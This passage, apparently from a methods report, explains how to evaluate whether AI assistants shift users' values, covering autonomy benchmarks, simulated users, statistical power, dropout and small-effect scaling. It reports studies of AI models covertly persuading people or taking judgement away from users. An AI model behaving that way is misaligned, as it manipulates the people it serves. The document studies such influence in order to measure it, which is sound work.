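All four conditions used the same underlying model, so a questionnaire given to it beforehand would have produced one profile, but its effect on people ranged from about ten points to nothing. Shen and colleagues suggest that participants already agreed with many of the helpful aims, so their views could not shift much further. By the same reasoning, an assistant that favours independence may have little effect on pupils who already put independence first, and a considerable effect on pupils like Ines.

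Users also bring their own habits and expectations. In Hwang, Li and colleagues' *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 people who already had an AI companion all talked to the same plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and the two views began to converge from the third week.

### Scoring replies for respect for users' autonomy

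Benchmarks are fixed sets of test messages with a scoring rule. *Who's in Charge?* includes one for replies that take judgement away from users. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending where a reply could do this, such as when a user asks what to do. The researchers instructed a smaller model to give such replies and kept the 360 conversations in which it did so most often. They then collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus classified the replies. If a user asked for a value judgement, a direct answer counted against the model. Refusing, asking for consent or turning the question back to the user's own values counted in its favour.

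The researchers used the benchmark to test a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like and is used to train assistants. When it chose the best of up to 32 replies, the share of chosen replies that took judgement away from users changed little. Training on such preferences would therefore do little to correct the problem, at least on these messages.

The researchers found pairs of replies that gave identical advice but got different labels because one added something like "but you know best". A company could improve its score by adding that phrase to every reply. The scoring rule also assumes that turning a question back to the user is better than answering it, but a pupil who asks whether it is wrong to copy a friend's essay should get an answer. Because the researchers chose the 360 messages for their difficulty, the scores don't measure how often the problem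 arises in ordinary use.

Some benchmarks use human participants. Shen and colleagues describe DeliberationBench, a randomised trial with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals. It compares how opinions change after people talk to a model with how they change in deliberative polls, where people study and discuss an issue before answering again. Opinions generally moved in the same direction in both. The benchmark is useful for evaluators who accept informed discussion as the standard for good influence, but it costs as much as other experiments because it requires a randomised trial.

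### Letting one model play the user

Most benchmarks score one reply at a time, so they can miss problems that take longer to appear. In the Claude records, conversations that distorted users' picture of reality usually escalated, with the user building on each confirmation the AI gave. Evaluators can test for this by having a second model play a user with a set age, opinions and aims, running the conversation for a hundred messages or more, and scoring every reply. Ines's assistant, for example, might ask balanced questions at first but stop bringing up her parents by message 40.

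Conversations with simulated users are a fair test of the assistant's behaviour if the simulated users write roughly as real pupils do. A simulated user who gives in at once, or never changes the subject, would produce conversations that few pupils would have. To check this, evaluators can compare message length, topics and the frequency of disagreement with those in a sample of real conversations.

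Shen and colleagues' results suggest that it would be premature to question the simulated user afterwards and treat any change in her answers as an estimate of the effect on people. When the researchers asked language models to predict how far participants' beliefs had moved, the predictions correlated only about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes, accounting for about 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. The models also consistently underestimated the size of the changes. They had the advantage of working from real people's messages, which a simulation has to invent.

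A simulated user should first reproduce experiments on people that its underlying model can't have seen in training. The table takes Shen's human results, rounded, and adds two imaginary simulators:

| Condition | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim, general advice | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Harmful aim, tailored advice | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Helpful aim, general advice | −3 | −1 | 8 |
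| Helpful aim, tailored advice | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Simulator B gets the largest effects nearly right but also predicts effects where people showed none, so a company using it would find influence in every condition. Simulator A shows about half the true change but gets the pattern right. If it did so across 20 or more conditions, evaluators could use it to choose which versions of an assistant to test on people, and perhaps double its estimates. They would need to repeat the check for a new age group, for values instead of beliefs, or for months of use instead of one conversation. Nobody can yet check its estimates of how values change over months of use, because the long trials needed for comparison haven't measured values.

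### What to do with a small budget

An evaluator with little money should start with the cheapest test that could make the next one unnecessary. The table omits values questionnaires given to the model because counting what the assistant does in its replies costs about the same and is more informative.

| Order | Source | Question it can answer | Reason to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few hundred fixed messages, including an autonomy benchmark | Do the assistant's single replies favour one value or take over users' judgements? | Go on in any case, since balanced replies may drift in a long conversation |
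| 2 | Long conversations with simulated users | Does the assistant's behaviour change over a hundred messages? | Steps 1 or 2 reveal a clear slant |
| 3 | Conversation records, with consent | How many real users meet the slant, how often and on which topics? | More than a handful of users meet it |
| 4 | A short survey of the same users every few months | Do values and use change together, and which tends to change first? | Use predicts later values, or the company plans an update |
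| 5 | The same survey before and after an update that reaches only some users | Did users' values shift when the assistant's behaviour changed? | The shift is large enough to matter, which justifies paying for a randomised experiment |

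## Analysing change over time and judging its size

If a cheap survey suggests that the careers assistant shifts its users' priorities, the evaluators may pay for a randomised experiment. They then have to work out how many pupils to recruit and, months later, how to interpret a difference of 0.1 SD between the groups. Much of the arithmetic depends on the measure's reliability and the correlation between people's first and last scores. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, complains that most evaluations based on before-and-after differences report neither.

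### Whether one pupil has changed

Suppose Ines's score for independence rises from 50 to 58 on a scale with an SD of 10. The scale's reliability is 0.8, and pupils' scores in week 0 correlate 0.7 with their scores in week 14. If scores are equally spread out both times, the reliability of the change is

$$\frac{\text{average reliability} - \text{correlation}}{1 - \text{correlation}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.7}{1 - 0.7} = 0.33$$

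Only a third of the variation in pupils' change scores reflects real differences in how much they changed. Subtracting the first score from the second removes whatever is stable about each pupil, which is most of what a good scale measures, but keeps the random error from both occasions.

The typical error in one of Ines's scores is 10 × √(1 − 0.8), or 4.5 points, and the typical error in the difference between two scores is 6.3 points. Her score would have to change by more than 12.4 points (1.96 × 6.3) before error alone became an unlikely explanation, so a rise of eight points is weak evidence that she has changed. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used this test, the Reliable Change Index, to classify people as improved, unchanged or worse after practice with a language model. The researchers estimated the error from fluctuations in the control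 group and reduced it by averaging the scores from two later conversations. Averaging Ines's scores from two later questionnaires would lower her threshold to 10.7 points.

Even if nobody changes, about 5 per cent of pupils will cross the threshold. Among 1,000 pupils, about 25 will appear to have become more independent and about 25 less independent. A company could use the first group in its advertising.

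Random errors affect comparisons of group averages much less, because they mostly cancel out. With 500 pupils in each group, the margin of error on the difference in average change is about one point, or 0.1 SD. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that if everyone changes by the same amount, the reliability of change is zero or undefined, even with a perfect measure. For example, if a tutor raised every pupil's score by exactly two points, the effect of 0.2 SD would be easy to detect, but pupils would not differ in how much they changed.

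Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that the two uses conflict because an experimental effect replicates best when nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, and that similarity makes it hard to rank people. Evaluators can therefore use a moderately reliable scale to judge the assistant but not to judge Ines. Still, *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable* notes that a scale with less error also makes group comparisons more powerful, provided the real differences between people stay the same.

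### How many people a study needs

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the formula for a comparison that adjusts for baseline scores:

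$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}\,(1 - r^2)$$

Here *d* is the effect in SDs, *r* is the correlation between first and last scores, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. The table gives the total for two equal groups.

| True effect | No baseline | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 240 | 180 | 90 |
| 0.15 SD | 1,400 | 1,050 | 500 |
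| 0.034 SD | 27,000 | 20,000 | 9,800 |

The last row shows the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion in Kalla's experiment. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so detecting effects this small requires either a very large study or a very good baseline.

Assuming a correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for a long study. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between baseline and follow-up in 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower correlations when the measurements were further apart. In the Dutch study, the average correlation for values was 0.53 after one year. If *r* is 0.6 over the careers assistant's 14 weeks, detecting 0.15 SD requires about 890 pupils for two groups or 1,340 for three. Allowing for 20 per cent to drop out raises the three-group total to about 1,680. Assigning whole classes would multiply that total by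 the design effect.

Some researchers subtract the baseline instead of adjusting for it. The last term of the formula then becomes 2 − 2*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a study that subtracts the baseline needs as many people as one that ignores it, and at 0.3 it needs 40 per cent more.

### Why small studies overstate effects

In a small study, only a large estimate can reach significance. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) works through a case with a true effect of 0.20 SD and power of 13 per cent. In that case, an estimate has to exceed 0.49 SD to be significant, so an estimate exactly equal to the true effect would not be.

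The same thing would happen to an assistant with a true effect of 0.15 SD, here without a baseline measure:

| People in each group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 0.39 SD | 0.49 SD |
| 200 | 32% | 0.20 SD | 0.26 SD |
| 700 | 80% | 0.10 SD | 0.17 SD |

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that this exaggeration always increases as power falls. It is common in practice: in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), the median power of the randomised trials studied was only 13 per cent, at which a significant result overstates the effect about 2.9 times on average.

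Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking estimates towards zero by an amount that depends on their precision. If τ is the typical size of real effects in a field and *s* is the standard error (the typical sampling error of the estimate), then

$$\text{shrunken estimate} = \text{estimate} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

If real effects are typically about 0.1 SD (τ = 0.1), the estimate of 0.49 SD from 50 people per group (*s* = 0.2) shrinks to 0.10 SD, while the estimate of 0.17 SD from 700 per group (*s* = 0.053) shrinks only to 0.13 SD. The choice of τ is the weak point, because there are too few good studies of AI and values to establish how large a typical effect is.

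*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used a sample planned to detect only large effects, with a stated minimum of 21 people for the main analysis. Planning a sample this way is reasonable for testing whether an effect is very large, but poor for estimating its size.

### Everyone assigned, or only those who used it

Analysing people as assigned means comparing everyone offered the assistant with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did this in a trial of Flourish, a well-being app, including all participants regardless of how much they engaged with it. If people who never opened the app were left out, the groups being compared would no longer be the ones formed by random assignment.

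Take 1,000 pupils, half of them offered the careers assistant. Sixty per cent of those offered it use it, and nobody else can. Pupils who would use it if offered already value independence more, and using it adds one point on a scale with an SD of 10:

| | Would use it (60%) | Would not (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the assistant | 54 | 48 | 51.6 |
| Not offered it | 53 | 48 | 51.0 |

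Comparing users with non-users in the first row gives a gap of 6 points (0.6 SD), and comparing users with the whole control group gives 3 points. Both gaps mostly reflect differences between kinds of pupil. Comparing the groups as assigned gives 0.6 points (0.06 SD), the true effect of offering the assistant.

To recover the effect on users, divide by the difference in use:

$$\frac{51.6 - 51.0}{0.60 - 0} = 1 \text{ point}$$

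As in the earlier example with ChatGPT, this assumes that the offer affects people only through their use of the tool. It also widens the margin of error, here from 0.10 SD to 0.17 SD.

Estimating an effect per conversation also requires assuming that the twentieth conversation has as much effect as the first. If users have 20 conversations each, the average across everyone offered the assistant is 12, and dividing 0.06 SD by 12 gives 0.005 SD per conversation. Only an experiment that randomly varies the number of conversations can test that assumption.

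### When people leave the study

Dropout can make an assistant appear to change pupils' values when it has not. Suppose 100 pupils use the assistant and 100 do not, and in each group 50 put independence before family duty. The assistant changes nobody's values, but its questions irritate 20 pupils who put family first, and they stop answering surveys. In the control group, 10 pupils drop out, five who put independence first and five who put family first. Among the pupils who still answer, 50 of 80 in the assistant group now put independence first, compared with 45 of 90 in the control group.

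| | Assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who answer | 80 | 90 |
| Of these, put independence first | 50 (62.5%) | 45 (50%) |
| If no missing pupil puts independence first | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| If every missing pupil does | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The survey shows a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Combining the extreme cases gives a lowest possible difference of 50 − 55 = −5 points and a highest of 70 − 45 = +25 points. The true difference, zero, lies within these bounds. Random sampling error widens the range of uncertainty further.

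These bounds assume nothing about why people left, so they are often too wide to be useful. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), some participants talked about the environment with AI avatars, including a beluga whale. The first stage had 576 people, and the final sample for the follow-up had 287. For a yes-or-no question, losing half of each group leaves the bounds 100 percentage points apart. The six groups kept similar numbers of people, 45 to 52 each, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because a whale and a plain text chatbot could lose different kinds of people at the same rate.

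A more practical approach is to calculate how much the people who left would have to differ from those who stayed to overturn the result. If pupils who stay with the assistant average 0.15 SD above a control group with no dropouts, and 20 per cent of the assistant group left, the leavers would have to average 0.75 SD below the stayers to cancel the difference (0.15 ÷ 0.20). Evaluators can compare this with the gap in starting scores between leavers and stayers. The result would be fairly safe if that gap were 0.1 SD, but not if it were 0.6 SD.

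### Fading, persistence and growth

A baseline and one later measurement can show that two groups differ at a particular time, but not how the difference developed. Each row below gives a possible gap between the assistant group and the control group, in standard deviations (SDs). Pupils lose access to the assistant after week 14.

| Pattern | Week 5 | Week 10 | Week 14 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
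| Novelty that wears off | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Early shift that persists | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Growth that depends on use | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Growth that continues without the assistant | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Surveys in weeks 0 and 14 alone would give the same result in all four cases. Persistence at week 26 is the last figure divided by the one before it, which gives 20, 100, 13 and 140 per cent.

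Mohiyeddini recommends fitting separate slopes to separate phases. For this study, the model for each pupil is

$$\text{score} = \text{start} + a \times \text{weeks with access} + b \times \text{weeks since access ended} + \text{error}$$

For the third row, comparing *a* and *b* between groups gives a gain of about 0.011 SD a week during use and a loss of 0.011 SD a week afterwards. Such a model needs at least four measurements, preferably five or more. The careers study has five, but only one after access ends, so adding a short survey in week 18 would help show whether any effect disappears quickly or slowly. Mohiyeddini also argues that a before-and-after difference misrepresents change, because change is a process. That seems too strong for a randomised comparison, where the gap between groups on a given date is a good answer if a decision falls on that date.

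A single follow-up also can't show whether an effect will keep fading at the same rate or level off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If it kept shrinking by 60 per cent every month, about 1 per cent would remain after five months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' separate experiments with debaters, however, about 15 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Fading may therefore slow down, although a comparison between different studies is only suggestive.

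To claim that an effect has faded or grown, researchers have to test the change itself. Suppose the effect is 0.15 SD in week 14 and 0.08 SD in week 26, each with a margin of error of 0.10 SD. The first is significant and the second is not, but the fall of 0.07 SD has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD if the errors in the two estimates correlate at 0.6, so the data are consistent with no fading. The growth that the Hong Kong study reported after two weeks is unsupported for the same reason.

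### Reporting that nothing happened

"No significant difference" can mean several things. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, sorts results by comparing the confidence interval with the smallest effect that matters, which researchers must choose before they collect data. Suppose a tutor is meant to make pupils check answers, and a change of 0.15 SD in either direction would matter:

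| Estimate (95 per cent interval) | Significant? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD (−0.20 to 0.30) | No | Inconclusive: a useful benefit and a real harm are both possible |
| −0.05 SD (−0.18 to 0.08) | No | No useful benefit, but harm is still possible |
| 0.01 SD (−0.07 to 0.09) | No | No effect large enough to matter |
| 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11) | Yes | Probably a real effect, but too small to matter |

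The formal version is an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. It tests separately whether the effect is below the upper limit and whether it is above the lower limit. A result passes both tests at the 5 per cent level if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the limits. *That's just like, your opinion, man* applied this rule in a study of how repetition affects opinions. If the careers assistant has no effect, a study needs about 970 pupils across two groups for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an effect of 0.15 SD in either direction, slightly more than it needs to detect an effect of that size.

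Choosing the limit is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where a difference of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale matters because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better. Nobody has a comparable figure for values. Evaluators can at least express a limit as a share of people and ask a panel whether that share would concern them.

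*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a null result well. The researchers randomly assigned American voters to discuss policy issues with language models and found an average shift of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. That shift came from conversations in which they had told the model to argue one side. Without that instruction they detected no effect, and the interval excluded even the smallest effect they had registered as meaningful. From the pooled figure alone, readers would conclude that ordinary conversations persuade people. If the paper had said only that the effect was "not significant", without giving the interval, they could not tell whether the study had been too small.

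Tanboga also warns against using the observed effect to calculate power after a study. A result exactly at the 5 per cent significance threshold always gives about 50 per cent power, whatever the sample size. The calculation adds no information beyond what is already in the confidence interval.

### Many outcomes, many analyses, many subgroups

Testing 20 outcomes produces false alarms, and the simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 20, which gives 0.25 per cent. A study with 80 per cent power for one outcome has only about 41 per cent power at this stricter threshold, and needs almost twice as many people to get back to 80 per cent. The results that pass will also exaggerate the effect more, because an estimate has to be larger to pass. It is usually better to name one main outcome, test it at the full 5 per cent, and treat the others as leads for a later study.

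Researchers can also analyse the same outcome several times, by dropping unusual answers, changing the adjustment or scoring the scale differently. Four independent analyses would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 to 19 per cent. Analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the real chance is somewhere between those figures. In *Brief chatbot interactions*, the overall test of persuasion after two weeks had a p-value of 0.043 after the researchers removed two outliers. Removing them may have been sensible, but when a result is that close to the 0.05 threshold, readers need to know whether the researchers set the rule for removing outliers before they saw the data.

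Researchers can deal with this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the outcome measure, sample size, exclusions and analysis plan in advance. Preregistration can't fix a bad measure or the wrong control group. Researchers may still depart from the plan, provided they say so and report the results of both the planned and revised analyses.

A similar error is to conclude that two subgroups respond differently because only one shows a significant effect. Suppose the assistant's effect is 0.20 SD among girls and 0.10 SD among boys, each with a margin of error of 0.15. Only the effect among girls is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.10 SD with a margin of 0.21, so there is no good evidence that girls respond more. Detecting a difference between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Aldahoul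 and colleagues tested whether news consumption, interest in politics or familiarity with language models changed the effect, and found that none did. The effect did differ significantly by party identification, even after correction for multiple tests, but in the opposite direction from the one they expected. Researchers should test such a result in a new sample before anyone acts on it.

### From standard deviations to people

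If answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and everyone shifts by *d* SDs, the share of people on one side of an evenly split question rises from 50 per cent to Φ(*d*), the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *d* SDs above its mean. A shift of 0.034 SD raises the share to 51.4 per cent, or about 14,000 more people in every million. This is a net figure, so more people than that may have switched sides, some in each direction.

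The same shift matters differently for rare views. If 1 per cent of people held a view, the share would rise to about 1.1 per cent. That is only 950 more people in a million, but it increases the number who hold the view by nearly a tenth.

Evaluators should check the model against real answers where they can. On the yes-or-no question in Kalla's experiment, the covert effect was 1 percentage point, close to the predicted 1.4. The open conversation's effect was 21 points, well above the 14 predicted for an evenly split group. Many people may have been close to changing sides, or the question may have measured something the full scale did not.

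The uncertainty also needs converting to people per million. Equal groups and a correlation of 0.8 would give a margin of roughly 0.05 SD, so the range around the estimate of 14,000 more people per million would run from 6,000 fewer to 33,000 more.

### Do tiny effects matter when millions use the same system?

An effect too small to notice in any one person can still decide a close vote if it reaches everyone who uses the same assistant. *Brief chatbot interactions* argues that with billions of users, even subtle effects can add up to large changes over time. Mitchell and colleagues add that persuasion spread across many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one, so the usual short tests could miss it.

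Sceptics can reply that if AI has no effect on each user, reaching many users won't create one. Tadepalli sees no sign of strong AI persuasion outside studies, and points out that every campaign and intelligence agency already has access to these systems. Aldahoul and colleagues, summarising research, say that most influences from news media and political campaigns have minimal effects that fade quickly.

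Much of the disagreement turns on how effects accumulate. Suppose each eight weeks of use adds 0.034 SD, and a fraction *k* of the accumulated shift survives to the end of the next eight weeks. After *n* periods the total is

$$0.034 \times \frac{1 - k^n}{1 - k}$$

| Share surviving each eight weeks | Shift after five years |
|---|---|
| 16% (40 per cent a month) | 0.04 SD |
| 90% | 0.33 SD |
| 100% | 1.1 SD |

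The change in the first row is negligible for most purposes, while the change in the last would be one of the largest ever recorded in attitudes. All three rows are consistent with the same eight-week result, so it is worth measuring whether an effect persists even when it is tiny at first. The table also assumes that the 30th period adds as much as the first, but later periods may add less if people get used to a system's arguments or their attitudes have little room left to change.

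Effects can also partly cancel across people, as the leanings of human teachers can. If 70 per cent of users have an assistant that moves them 0.034 SD one way and 30 per cent have one that moves them equally far the other way, the average shifts by 0.014 SD. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models and found that their overall political positions varied widely, so some cancelling is plausible in politics. They also found that a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. A model that looks moderate overall could therefore still shift its users' views on particular questions. Language models seem to lean the same way more often on personal values, so effects on those may cancel less.

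Reference bias is a further problem for measuring small effects, and adding participants doesn't fix it. It can move questionnaire scores by 0.1 to 0.2 SD, several times the 0.034 SD at issue. If an assistant changes how its users understand the questions, the estimate will be biased even in a study of a million people. The sceptics are right that nobody should multiply a shift of 0.03 SD by the world's population without evidence that it is real, lasting and shared. But dismissing the worry requires the same evidence, which an eight-week trial of one policy question can't provide.

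### Signs of a weak study

Readers can spot most serious problems without redoing the analysis:

- The headline concerns values or character, but the questions ask about satisfaction or one particular opinion.
- The study has a few dozen people in each group and reports an effect larger than those of years of schooling.
- The main evidence is that heavy users differ from light users.
- The paper gives the number of people who finished but not how many started in each group.
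- One group's result is significant, another's is not, and nobody tested the difference between them.
- The authors say that an effect lasts, but measured it once, minutes after the conversation.
- "No effect" appears without a confidence interval or a smallest effect that would matter.
- The registered main outcome is missing from the abstract, or has moved to an appendix.
- The paper multiplies a small average by the number of users worldwide and leaves out the margin of error.
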